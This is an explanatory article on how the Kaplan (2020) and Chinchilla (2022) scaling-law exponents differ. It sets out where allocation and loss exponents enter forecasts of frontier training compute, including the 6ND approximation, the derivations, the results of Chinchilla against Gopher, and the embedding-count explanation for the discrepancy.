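# How revised neural scaling-law exponents change forecasts of frontier training compute

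## What scaling exponents are and where they enter a compute forecast

Neural scaling laws are equations that relate a neural network's error to its size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used in training. For language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, these relations are regular enough that researchers can train a set of small models, fit a curve and estimate the error of a much larger one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), from OpenAI, gave influential estimates of these relations. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, substantially revised the exponents, which are the numbers that set how fast one quantity grows or shrinks as another grows.

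AI forecasters use scaling-law equations to estimate how much computation a future system will need. Many forecasts combine this with an estimate of when a developer will be able to pay for that computation. A changed exponent can shift the estimated need by orders of magnitude, which also shifts the forecast date. The direction and size of the shift depend on whether the forecaster holds fixed the model's size, its error, or the growth of computing budgets.

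### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. N is the number of parameters; GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion. During training, a program feeds text to the model and adjusts the parameters so that the model better predicts the next token, which is a whole word or a fragment of one. Kaplan and colleagues' dataset contained 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word. D is the number of tokens a model processes in training.

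Researchers measure the error as a loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The model's loss, L, is the average over many tokens, measured in nats. A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8 nats. At a loss of 2 nats, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%. A lower loss is better, but it can't reach zero because most sentences can continue in several ways. The part of the loss that no amount of scaling removes is the irreducible loss, E, and the remainder, L − E, is the reducible loss.

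Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second.

### Why training compute is about 6ND

For every token, training runs through the network twice. In the forward pass the model computes its prediction, and each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. In the backward pass the program works out how each parameter should change. This costs about twice as much, 4N, because at each layer the program calculates derivatives with respect to the layer's inputs as well as its parameters. The sum is 6N operations per token. Over D tokens:

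C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan and colleagues, who set out this count, left out the operations whose number depends on how much text the model reads at once. These are a small fraction of the total when the network's internal width is well above a twelfth of the length of that text in tokens, as it was for most of their models. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the approximation with a fuller count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and found that the fuller count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

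For example, DeepMind's Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. That is close to the 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP used to train Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters whose compute budget Chinchilla was meant to match.

Because compute depends on the product of N and D, developers can use the same compute budget to train models of many different sizes. With 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a developer can train a model with 100 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, 50 billion on 2 trillion, or 200 billion on 500 billion. These models use the same compute but reach different losses. The compute-optimal choice is the pair of N and D that gives the lowest loss for the budget.

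### Loss exponents

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by some factor always multiplies the other by a corresponding factor, wherever on the curve one starts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines a basic scaling law in this form, where X can be parameters, tokens or compute:

L(X) = E + A · X^(−α)

Taking logarithms of the reducible loss, L − E, gives log(L − E) = log A − α log X, which is a straight line with slope −α on logarithmic axes. Here α is a loss exponent, and a tenfold increase in X multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−α).

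For language models these exponents are small. Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted their law without the floor E, found that doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only 5%. Zhao and Ren (2026) invert the equation in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* and show that halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much of the resource, which is 32 times as much at an exponent of 0.2 and 1,024 times as much at 0.1. Estimates of the compute needed to reach a particular loss are therefore very sensitive to errors in the exponent.

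A single exponent also covers only the power-law decline, the straight part of the curve. Zhao and Ren describe a plateau before it, where the model has seen too little data to do better than a crude guess, and a flattening after it, near the floor. Errors also grow with the distance of the extrapolation. If the exponent is off by 0.02, the predicted reducible loss is off by about 5% one order of magnitude beyond the data and by about 26% after five. An extrapolation of five orders of magnitude is realistic. In one of their main experiments, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models at nine compute budgets of up to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, while Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

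### Allocation exponents

An allocation exponent describes how a developer should divide a growing budget. If the best model size grows as a power of compute, then

N_opt ∝ C^a

and a is the allocation exponent. Since N times D is fixed at C/6, the best number of tokens must grow as C^(1−a). With a = 0.5, a tenfold budget goes into 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens. A higher value puts more of the increase into model size. The best-known change between the two studies was in this number, which fell from 0.73 in 2020 to about 0.5 in 2022.

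The allocation exponent a describes how the best model size grows with compute, not how good the resulting model is. Popular accounts often confuse it with the exponent for loss and read a lower a as a sign that models improve more slowly with compute. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law research, notes that two of the three methods Hoffmann and colleagues used fit the best N and D against compute but do not predict the loss at those points, which requires fitting a second power law. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, likewise treat the conflict between the studies as two discrepancies, one over allocation and one over how loss falls with compute, and analyse each in turn.

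### Deriving both exponents from one equation

The two kinds of exponent are distinct but related, and the third method of Hoffmann and colleagues shows how. They modelled the loss as a sum of three terms:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, interpreted as the entropy of natural text. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from using a finite model, because even a perfectly trained network with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor. The term B/D^β is the extra loss from finite training, because the model takes a limited number of steps on a limited sample of D tokens. The constants A, B, E, α and β come from fitting the equation to the measured losses of many training runs. The loss exponents are α for parameters and β for tokens.

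The task is to find the N that makes L as small as possible for a given C. The budget fixes the tokens once N is chosen, because D = C/(6N). Substituting this leaves N as the only unknown:

L(N) = E + A · N^(−α) + B · (6/C)^β · N^β

As N grows, the parameter term shrinks and the token term rises, because a larger model leaves less compute for data. At the minimum the derivative with respect to N is zero:

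−αA · N^(−α−1) + βB · (6/C)^β · N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives a condition that is easier to read:

αA · N^(−α) = βB · D^(−β)

The left side measures how much loss a one percent increase in parameters removes, and the right side does the same for tokens. The two sides are equal at the optimum, because otherwise the developer could lower the loss by shifting compute between parameters and tokens. Zhao and Ren add that there is only one such point, because the reducible loss at a fixed budget is strictly convex in log N.

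Solving the zero-derivative condition for N takes one more line:

N_opt^(α+β) = (αA/βB) · (C/6)^β

Raising both sides to the power 1/(α+β), and dividing C/6 by the result to get the tokens, yields the allocation:

N_opt ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D_opt ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

The allocation exponent is thus a = β/(α+β). The token exponent β is in the numerator of this formula for parameters because a high β makes the token penalty fall quickly as data grows. A modest increase in data then keeps that penalty in balance with the parameter penalty, and the rest of the budget can go into model size.

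For the loss, one puts these optimal values back into the two penalties. The parameter term A · N_opt^(−α) becomes proportional to C raised to −α × β/(α+β). The token term B · D_opt^(−β) becomes proportional to C raised to −β × α/(α+β), which is the same power. Their sum therefore follows a single power law:

L_opt − E ∝ C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

This γ is the loss exponent for compute, and it is always smaller than both α and β. If both equal 0.3, then a = 0.5 and γ = 0.15. With 100 times the compute, a developer can train a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the tokens. Each penalty then falls by a factor of 10^0.3, or about two, so the reducible loss roughly halves.

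Other made-up values show that a and γ can change independently. With α = β = 0.2, the allocation exponent is 0.5 and γ is 0.1. With α = β = 0.4, the allocation exponent is still 0.5, but γ doubles to 0.2, and halving the reducible loss takes 32 times the compute instead of 1,024 times. With α = 0.15 and β = 0.3, γ is again 0.1, but the allocation exponent rises to two thirds. *Skaling* (2026) is a published example of predicted losses changing while the allocation stays the same. It proposes a different formula for the loss that contains the same sum of a parameter penalty and a token penalty. Minimising the new formula still means minimising that sum, so the best split of a budget is the one Hoffmann and colleagues derived.

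The same algebra gives the optimal token-to-parameter ratio, D/N. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that this ratio scales as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, the exponent is zero and the optimal ratio is the same at every compute budget, so the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter depends on α and β being at least close. The derivation also replaces the 6 in C = 6ND with a general constant. That constant changes the optimal model size by a fixed factor but doesn't affect any exponent, so an error of a few percent in C = 6ND matters little here if it is about the same at all scales.

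### The two parts of a compute forecast

A compute forecast has a demand side and a supply side. In her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra asked when the compute to train a "transformative model" might become attainable, meaning one whose many copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's guide to the report divides the problem into how much compute it takes to train such a model with 2020 algorithms, and how likely it is that a developer can afford that much in a given year.

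On the demand side, the compute requirement is the number of FLOP the forecaster thinks a target requires. Cotra could not measure it directly, so she reasoned from the human brain and from evolution, with median estimates ranging from about 10^28 to about 10^41 FLOP. In four of her six hypotheses, which carry 75% of the weight, she bases the model's size on biology and then needs a scaling law to estimate how much training data a model of that size requires.

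The supply side of the forecast is the growth of the largest training runs. Cotra projected this growth from cheaper computation, a rising willingness to spend, and better algorithms, which let a developer do more with the same FLOP. A forecaster can also extrapolate from the compute of past record runs. Both methods produce a curve that rises over time, and the feasibility date is the year that curve crosses the compute requirement.

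### From factors of compute to years

If the largest run grows at a steady rate, the crossing point has a simple formula. Let C_0 be the compute of the largest run in a starting year t_0, let g be its growth in orders of magnitude per year, and let R be the compute requirement. The feasibility date is then

t = t_0 + log10(R/C_0)/g

Now suppose that a revised exponent multiplies the requirement by 10^k. The logarithm rises by k, and the date moves by

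k/g years

This expression doesn't include the starting point or the original requirement, so a forecaster who expected the target in 2030 and one who expected it in 2045 must both shift their dates by the same number of years, as long as they assume the same constant growth rate.

Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or g = 0.7. At that rate, a tenfold change in the compute requirement moves the forecast date by 1/0.7, or about 1.4 years. A threefold change moves it by about eight months, and a thousandfold change by about 4.3 years. The estimate's 90% confidence interval is four to six times a year, which gives a range of 1.3 to 1.7 years for the tenfold change.

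When training compute grows quickly, even a large error in the estimated requirement shifts the forecast date by only a few years. Slower growth makes the shift larger. Cotra assumed that after 2025 spending on the largest training runs would double every two years, while the price of computation would halve about every two and a half. Together these rates increase compute by 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, so a tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date by 3.7 years.

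How exponents affect the forecast date depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. For a fixed model size, the forecaster inverts the allocation law. If N_opt grows as C^a, the compute-optimal budget for a model of size N grows as N^(1/a). For a fixed loss, the forecaster inverts the loss law, and the compute required to reach loss L grows as (L − E)^(−1/γ). A forecaster who extrapolates from the compute of past runs uses neither exponent.

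| Held fixed | Where an exponent enters | What happens to the forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Requirement grows as N^(1/a) | Does a model of the same size need more compute under the revised allocation exponent, and how much later does it become feasible? |
| Loss | Requirement grows as (L − E)^(−1/γ) | Does the same loss need less compute, and how much earlier does it become feasible? |
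| Compute trend | Only in the split between parameters and tokens | Does the date of a given budget move at all, or only the kind of model that the budget buys? |

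## The exponents of 2020 and what they implied for large training runs

Kaplan and colleagues experimented on transformers, the network design that nearly all large language models use. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. These counts exclude the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers, because the loss followed a much cleaner trend without them. The training text was WebText2, a set of 20.3 million documents scraped from web links that had received at least three points on Reddit. The team trained on the full set of about 23 billion tokens and on subsets as small as 22 million.

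In each training step, the program processes one batch of text and adjusts the model's parameters once. Most runs used batches of 524,288 tokens, and the default length was 250,000 steps. Such a run processes 131 billion tokens, almost six passes over WebText2. For the largest model, this takes about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, so the study's implications for larger budgets were extrapolations.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also found that a network's shape hardly affected its loss at a fixed number of parameters, N. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The scaling law could therefore use N alone, without terms for depth or width.

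### Three loss exponents

Kaplan and colleagues fitted a separate power law for each resource, using experiments in which the other resources did not limit performance. They measured compute in petaFLOP/s-days, each equal to 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

| Resource | Fitted law | Effect of ten times as much | Increase that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 16% lower loss | 9,000-fold |
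| Tokens | L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 20% lower loss | 1,500-fold |
| Compute | L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | 11% lower loss | 1,000,000-fold |

For the parameter law, the team trained models of many sizes on all of WebText2 until they were close to convergence, when more training barely helps. For the token law, they trained a single 36-layer network on subsets of different sizes and used early stopping, ending each run when the loss on unseen text stopped falling. For the compute law, they took the best model at each amount of compute and corrected for an inefficient batch size.

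None of the three laws includes an irreducible loss, because Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of one in their data. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues refitted the language laws with the much larger GPT-3 models in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), but still could not estimate an irreducible loss. Their exponents were slightly lower, at 0.070 for parameters and 0.048 for compute.

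### From learning curves to the allocation exponent

The three laws don't say how to divide a budget between a larger model and longer training. For that, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a fourth equation to the learning curves, which record how the loss of each model fell as training went on:

L(N, S) = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (S_c/S)^0.76

S is the number of training steps, and N_c and S_c are constants. The first term is the loss that a model of size N would reach with unlimited training, and the second is the extra loss from stopping after S steps. Training for ten times as many steps cuts the second term to about a sixth, whereas using ten times as many parameters lowers the first term by only 16%. Most of a larger budget should therefore go into parameters.

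Turning this into an allocation also requires a rule for the batch size. Larger batches make the adjustment at each step more reliable, but beyond the critical batch size, extra tokens per step save little time and waste compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that the critical batch size depends on the loss and not directly on model size. It grows as L^(−4.8), so it doubles each time the loss falls by about 13%.

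Training compute is then C = 6NBS, where B is the batch size in tokens. Minimising the loss at a fixed C gives a simple condition: the second term of the learning-curve equation should be about a tenth of the first, because 0.077/0.76 is about 0.1. Both terms then stay in proportion to the total loss, and every quantity in the budget becomes a power of L:

- N grows as L^(−1/0.077), or L^(−13.0)
- B grows as L^(−1/0.21), or L^(−4.8)
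- S grows as L^(−1/0.76), or L^(−1.3)

The product of parameters, batch size and steps is the compute, C, which grows as L^(−19.1), where L is the loss. Equivalently, the loss falls as C^(−0.052), close to the exponent of 0.050 that the team measured directly. Dividing each quantity's exponent by 19.1 gives the exponent for its growth with compute, which is 13.0/19.1 = 0.68 for parameters, 0.25 for batch size and 0.07 for steps.

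Kaplan and colleagues reported a slightly higher predicted exponent for parameters, 0.71, but adopted the 0.73 they got by directly fitting the best model size at each level of compute. With the loss falling as C^(−0.05), the critical batch size grows as C^0.24. This leaves C^0.03 for the number of steps, an exponent they considered small enough to be consistent with zero. The number of tokens, D, is batch size times steps, so it grows as C^0.27.

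For ten times the compute, the exponents give 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the tokens, with 7% more steps. For a billion times the compute, they give about 3.7 million times the parameters and batches 145 times as large, but fewer than twice as many steps, which affects how long large runs must last. Hoffmann and colleagues later traced part of the 0.73 exponent for parameters to the learning-rate schedule, which reduces the size of the model's updates over a run.

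The condition on the two terms also determines when to stop training, which is when the loss is still about 10% above the level where it would settle. Kaplan and colleagues compared this with a more usual practice of training to within 2% of that level. By their equations, stopping early reaches the same loss with 2.7 times the parameters, about an eighth of the steps and 65% less compute. The exact model size matters less, since a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute for the same loss.

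Other kinds of data seemed to confirm the result. Henighan and colleagues trained transformers on images, video, paired images and text, and mathematical problems, and found allocation exponents between 0.64 and 0.75. They had not expected the exponent to depend so little on the kind of data, and concluded that larger budgets should go mostly into larger models. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kaplan and McCandlish led both studies at the same laboratory, and any flaw in the methods they shared could have affected both results in the same way.

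### Two rules for data

Kaplan and colleagues give two rules for how data should grow with model size. The rules lead to very different estimates of how much data a model of a given size requires, which Cotra needed to know for her forecast.

One rule is about overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training text that don't carry over to new text. The team trained models of many sizes on subsets of many sizes and fitted

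L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(0.076/0.103) + D_c/D]^0.103

The penalty from overfitting depends on N^0.74/D, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and 0.74 is the ratio 0.076/0.103. To keep the penalty constant, a model eight times as large needs about five times the data. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimated that keeping the penalty below the random variation between runs requires D to be at least 5,000 × N^0.74, or about 23 billion tokens for a model with a billion parameters. WebText2 was just large enough for a model of that size, and the paper's largest models overfitted mildly.

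Under the other rule, which is about compute, the best N grows as C^0.73 and the best D as C^0.27, so D grows as N^(0.27/0.73), or N^0.37. A model ten times as large therefore needs 2.3 times the tokens, compared with 5.5 times under the overfitting rule.

The rules differ because D in the compute rule counts the tokens that the model processes, each only once, while D in the overfitting equation counts the distinct tokens in a fixed subset. The model trained on that subset repeatedly until early stopping ended the run, so it processed far more than D tokens. One pass through the smallest subset took only 40 steps.

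For this reason a forecaster can't set C = 6ND and minimize the loss in the overfitting equation, as the previous section did with the equation of Hoffmann and colleagues. 6ND is the compute for a single pass over the data, and the runs behind the overfitting equation made many passes. The calculation would give an allocation exponent of 1/(1 + 0.74), or 0.57, because the penalties inside the brackets fall as N^(−0.74) and D^(−1). That is closer to the 2022 value than 0.73 is, but only because the compute is miscounted. To allocate compute, Kaplan and colleagues used the learning-curve equation, which depends on the number of steps a model has actually taken.

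### The large models of 2020 and 2021

Language models were growing quickly before anyone had a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on Gopher, traces the growth from BERT (345 million parameters) through GPT-2 (1.5 billion) to T5 (11 billion). GPT-3 was then ten times as large as any earlier model that used all its parameters on every token.

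OpenAI used the 2020 law to design GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) explain that the law led them to train much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. They compare a GPT-3 version of about 3 billion parameters with RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model with 355 million. Both took roughly 50 petaFLOP/s-days to train, although the GPT-3 version is almost ten times as large.

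OpenAI trained all eight GPT-3 models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. Batch size rose with model size, from 0.5 million to 3.2 million tokens, so the smallest model took about 600,000 steps and the largest about 94,000. OpenAI had enough text to train on more tokens. Brown and colleagues used fewer than half of their 410 billion tokens of filtered web pages, but went through Wikipedia more than three times because they judged it to be of higher quality.

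Other developers used close to that number of tokens. AI21 Labs trained Jurassic-1 on 300 billion, and DeepMind used the same number for Gopher. Microsoft and NVIDIA used 270 billion for Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters and which *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes as the largest model of its kind. Google's LaMDA was an exception, with 168 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues, who collected these figures, connect the pattern to the 2020 law and to GPT-3's training set-up.

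The last column of the table below shows what Kaplan and colleagues' constants imply for each budget, assuming training at the critical batch size, which takes twice the minimum compute.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6ND), FLOP | Best size under the 2020 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 170 billion |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 310 billion |
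| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 320 billion |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 440 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 650 billion |

All five models are smaller than the 2020 law recommends for their compute budgets. Even Megatron-Turing NLG, at half a token per parameter, was trained on more text than the law recommends. Developers who trusted the law therefore had no reason to think their models had too little training data.

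In practice, developers put the whole increase in compute from one model to the next into size, which amounts to an allocation exponent of about 1. Megatron-Turing NLG has three times the parameters of GPT-3 but was trained on 10% fewer tokens, while the compute rule would have given it about 1.5 times as many tokens as GPT-3.

### Where the laws contradict each other

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their compute law and their token law could not both hold at larger scales.

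Under compute-optimal training, the number of tokens D grows only as C^0.27. The token law gives the lowest loss a model can reach from a given amount of text, and this limit falls as D^(−0.095). The limit therefore falls as C^(−0.026), rounded in the paper to C^(−0.03), while the compute law predicts that the loss falls faster, as C^(−0.050). On logarithmic axes both are straight lines, and the compute law's steeper line starts above the other, so they must cross at some budget. Beyond that budget, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the training text allows.

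The overfitting rule leads to the same difficulty. It requires data to grow as N^0.74, which is C^0.54 when N grows as C^0.73, but in compute-optimal training data grows only as C^0.27. A large enough model trained this way would overfit even if it never saw the same text twice.

Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10^4 petaFLOP/s-days, or 9 × 10^23 FLOP, with a model of about 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. That was roughly 700 times the compute of their largest default run. They warned that each figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The rounded figures also don't fit C = 6ND closely, since 6 × 10^12 × 10^12 is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, not 9 × 10^23.

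The location of the crossing is so uncertain because the lines are nearly parallel. For example, the paper's main text gives 4 × 10^10 tokens for a compute-optimal run of one petaFLOP/s-day, while its appendix gives 2 × 10^10. The published laws cross at about 10^4 petaFLOP/s-days with the lower figure and about 10^5 with the higher one. Henighan and colleagues, who found the same conflict in models of small images, showed that changing the allocation exponent by only 5% moves the crossing a long way.

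Developers reached this region within about two years. GPT-3 used roughly a third of the crossing compute, and Brown and colleagues saw only small departures from the power law up to that point. Gopher used about 60%. Megatron-Turing NLG, at 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly matched the central estimate. Later runs have far exceeded the upper end of the range. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is nearly 600 times the crossing compute.

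For a budget of that size, the 2020 constants give a model with about 70 trillion parameters trained on only 1.1 trillion tokens. The compute law predicts a loss of about 1.26 nats, but the token law puts the lowest loss attainable from 1.1 trillion tokens at about 1.45 nats. A forecaster who used only the compute law would not see this contradiction, because that law fits well wherever the team had data.

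Researchers interpreted the crossing in different ways. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that it marks the point where a transformer has extracted all the reliable information in text, in which case 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of the irreducible loss. Henighan and colleagues suggested instead that larger models learn more from each token, so their learning curves approach the limit set by the token law. Once the curves reach that limit, the loss can fall only as fast as the limit does, so the compute curve would bend and the best balance between parameters and tokens might change. A blog post about their paper, *the scaling inconsistency*, presented this argument favorably and concluded from it that the amount of data would soon replace model size as the active constraint.

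On either reading, at least one of the compute law, the token law and the allocation exponent of 0.73 has to fail at or before the crossing. That is a serious problem for long-range forecasts, which apply the exponents well past this point. The lowest of Cotra's median estimates for a transformative model, about 10^28 FLOP, is more than ten thousand times the compute at which the laws cross.

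## The exponents of 2022 and why the two estimates differ

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 transformers, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most had more than 500 million parameters, while many of the models used to derive the 2020 law had fewer than 100 million. The training text came from MassiveText, DeepMind's collection of web pages, books, news and computer code. The team used these runs to estimate the allocation exponent in three ways.

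### Three estimates of the allocation exponent

One method keeps a set of model sizes fixed and varies the number of tokens. The team trained models with 70 million to 10 billion parameters, running each size four times for lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16. Each run produced a curve of loss against compute. At 1,500 levels of compute, the team found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its parameters and tokens. A straight line fitted to the recorded sizes against compute, on logarithmic axes, has a slope of 0.50.

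Another method keeps compute fixed and varies model size. For each of nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, the team trained models of different sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allowed. The final loss is lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models have too few parameters and the largest have processed too little text. That size is the best one for the budget. Across the nine budgets, the best size grows as compute raised to the power 0.49.

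The last method fits the three-term loss equation from the first section to the final losses from both sets of runs. The allocation exponent calculated from the fitted α and β is 0.46. Since this method reuses the same runs, it checks the analysis but adds no new measurements.

| Method | Allocation exponent a | 10th to 90th percentile | Growth in parameters for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
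| Fixed sizes, varied tokens | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 | 3.2-fold |
| Fixed compute, varied sizes | 0.49 | 0.462 to 0.534 | 3.1-fold |
| Fitted loss formula | 0.46 | 0.454 to 0.455 | 2.9-fold |
| 2020 law, for comparison | 0.73 | not given | 5.4-fold |

The percentiles come from repeating each fit on 100 random samples of 80% of the data. They measure how much the estimate depends on which runs are in the sample, but they don't capture errors that affect all runs alike. The team also repeated the fixed-compute method on two other datasets and found exponents of 0.50 for C4, a collection of web pages, and 0.53 for code from GitHub.

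A power law only approximates these results. When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the low, middle and high thirds of the points from the training curves, the lines had different slopes. They concluded that the best models at very large budgets may be even smaller than their exponents imply.

### The fitted loss formula

The formula with its published constants is

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

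The team found the constants by minimising the gap between predicted and observed losses, using a measure that gives little weight to outliers. The formula fits the runs that used the least compute worst, so the measure treats many of them as outliers and the larger runs dominate the result. Because of the curvature in the data, the formula gives smaller models than the other methods do. For Gopher's compute budget, it gives 40 billion parameters, against 67 billion from the training curves. Besiroglu and colleagues later traced the disagreement to faults in the fitting and rounding, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*.

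Even so, the formula shows that the large models of 2020 and 2021 had too many parameters for the amount of data they were trained on. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the parameter term is 0.05 nats and the token term is 0.25. At the optimum, the token term is 0.34/0.28, or 1.2, times the parameter term. Gopher's ratio is nearly five, so DeepMind could have lowered the loss by using the same compute to train a smaller model on more tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the terms are 0.08 and 0.16, and the predicted loss is about 0.06 nats lower than Gopher's.

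### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind tested the prediction by training that model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as Gopher.

Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of English text and code. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4% and did worse on only four.

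Some of this advantage has other causes. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that Chinchilla's training text, which is four times as large, is more likely to include passages from the test sets, so they put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench than on the Pile. They had also changed the optimizer, which adjusts the parameters, and had stored the parameters at higher precision during training. In a trial at a fixed size of 680 million parameters, these two changes clearly lowered the loss.

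A smaller experiment avoids these problems. At 10^21 FLOP, the training-curve method predicts an optimal size of 2.86 billion parameters, and the 2020 law predicts 4.68 billion. The team trained one model close to each size with the same batch size, learning rate and proportions. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

Each comparison shows that the 2020 law gives too large a model at one budget, but measuring the allocation exponent requires more than one budget. The evidence for a value near 0.5 comes from the 400 smaller runs, nearly all of which used less than a hundredth of Chinchilla's compute.

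### The suspected cause: learning-rate decay

The learning rate sets how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step. Developers usually raise it from zero over a short warmup and then lower it gradually until training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for nearly all their runs, with a 3,000-step warmup and a decay to zero over the full 131 billion tokens. To estimate the loss after 5 billion tokens, for example, they used the loss at that point in such a run, when the learning rate was still high.

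Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that this had caused the high exponent. A model reaches a lower loss if the learning-rate decay finishes when training does, and in their tests the final loss was noticeably higher when the decay was planned to last over 25% longer than the training. Losses measured partway through a long schedule therefore make short training look worse than it is. They argued that this contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

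In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) pointed out a gap in this argument. The tests showed that a badly matched learning-rate decay raises the loss, but not that it changes which model size is best. If the loss rises by a similar amount at every size, the best size stays the same. Two groups working independently in 2024 found other causes.

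### How leaving out the embeddings raises the exponent

Pearce and Song started from the fact that Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their counts of both parameters and compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. The choice hardly matters for a large model, but embeddings can make up most of a small one, because even a tiny network needs an embedding for every token in its vocabulary.

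The two parts of the network grow at different rates. A transformer with l layers of width d has about 12ld² parameters outside the embeddings. If depth and width grow in proportion, this count grows as d³. The embeddings hold one number per unit of width for each vocabulary entry, so they grow only as d, which is the cube root of the rest. Pearce and Song therefore write the total as

N_total = N + ωN^(1/3)

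where N excludes the embeddings. A fit to the models in the 2022 study gives ω = 47,491. Under this formula, the embeddings make up half of a model with about 20 million parameters in total, but only 0.3% of a model the size of Chinchilla.

Next, they put this total into the 2022 loss formula, set compute to 6ND without the embeddings, and solved for the best N. The result is no longer a power law, so the exponent changes with model size. Its values at the two extremes follow from the formula for the allocation exponent, β/(α+β):

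- In the smallest models, nearly all parameters are embeddings, and the total grows as N^(1/3). A loss exponent of α for total parameters becomes α/3 for N, and the allocation exponent becomes β/(α/3 + β), or 0.76.
- In the largest models, the embeddings are negligible and the exponent returns to β/(α+β), or 0.51.

Between the extremes, the exponent is higher than at either one. Adding 1% to N increases the total parameter count by only a third of a percent when embeddings dominate, but by almost 1% once they no longer matter. While this effect is growing, extra parameters outside the embeddings become steadily more valuable compared with extra tokens, so the best N rises steeply with compute. The following values come from evaluating the equation at several sizes, using the constants as corrected by Besiroglu and colleagues.

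| Parameters without embeddings | Embeddings as a share of the total | Local allocation exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 96% | 0.83 |
| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 5% | 0.54 |
| 10 billion | 1% | 0.52 |

The 2020 study covered models from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, so a single straight line through its results averages over the region where the exponent is too high. Pearce and Song showed by simulation that data following the 2022 law can yield an exponent close to the 2020 one. They generated training curves from the 2022 formula for 20 models in that size range and fitted a power law to the best model sizes, excluding embedding parameters. The exponent was 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones, compared with 0.73 in the 2020 law.

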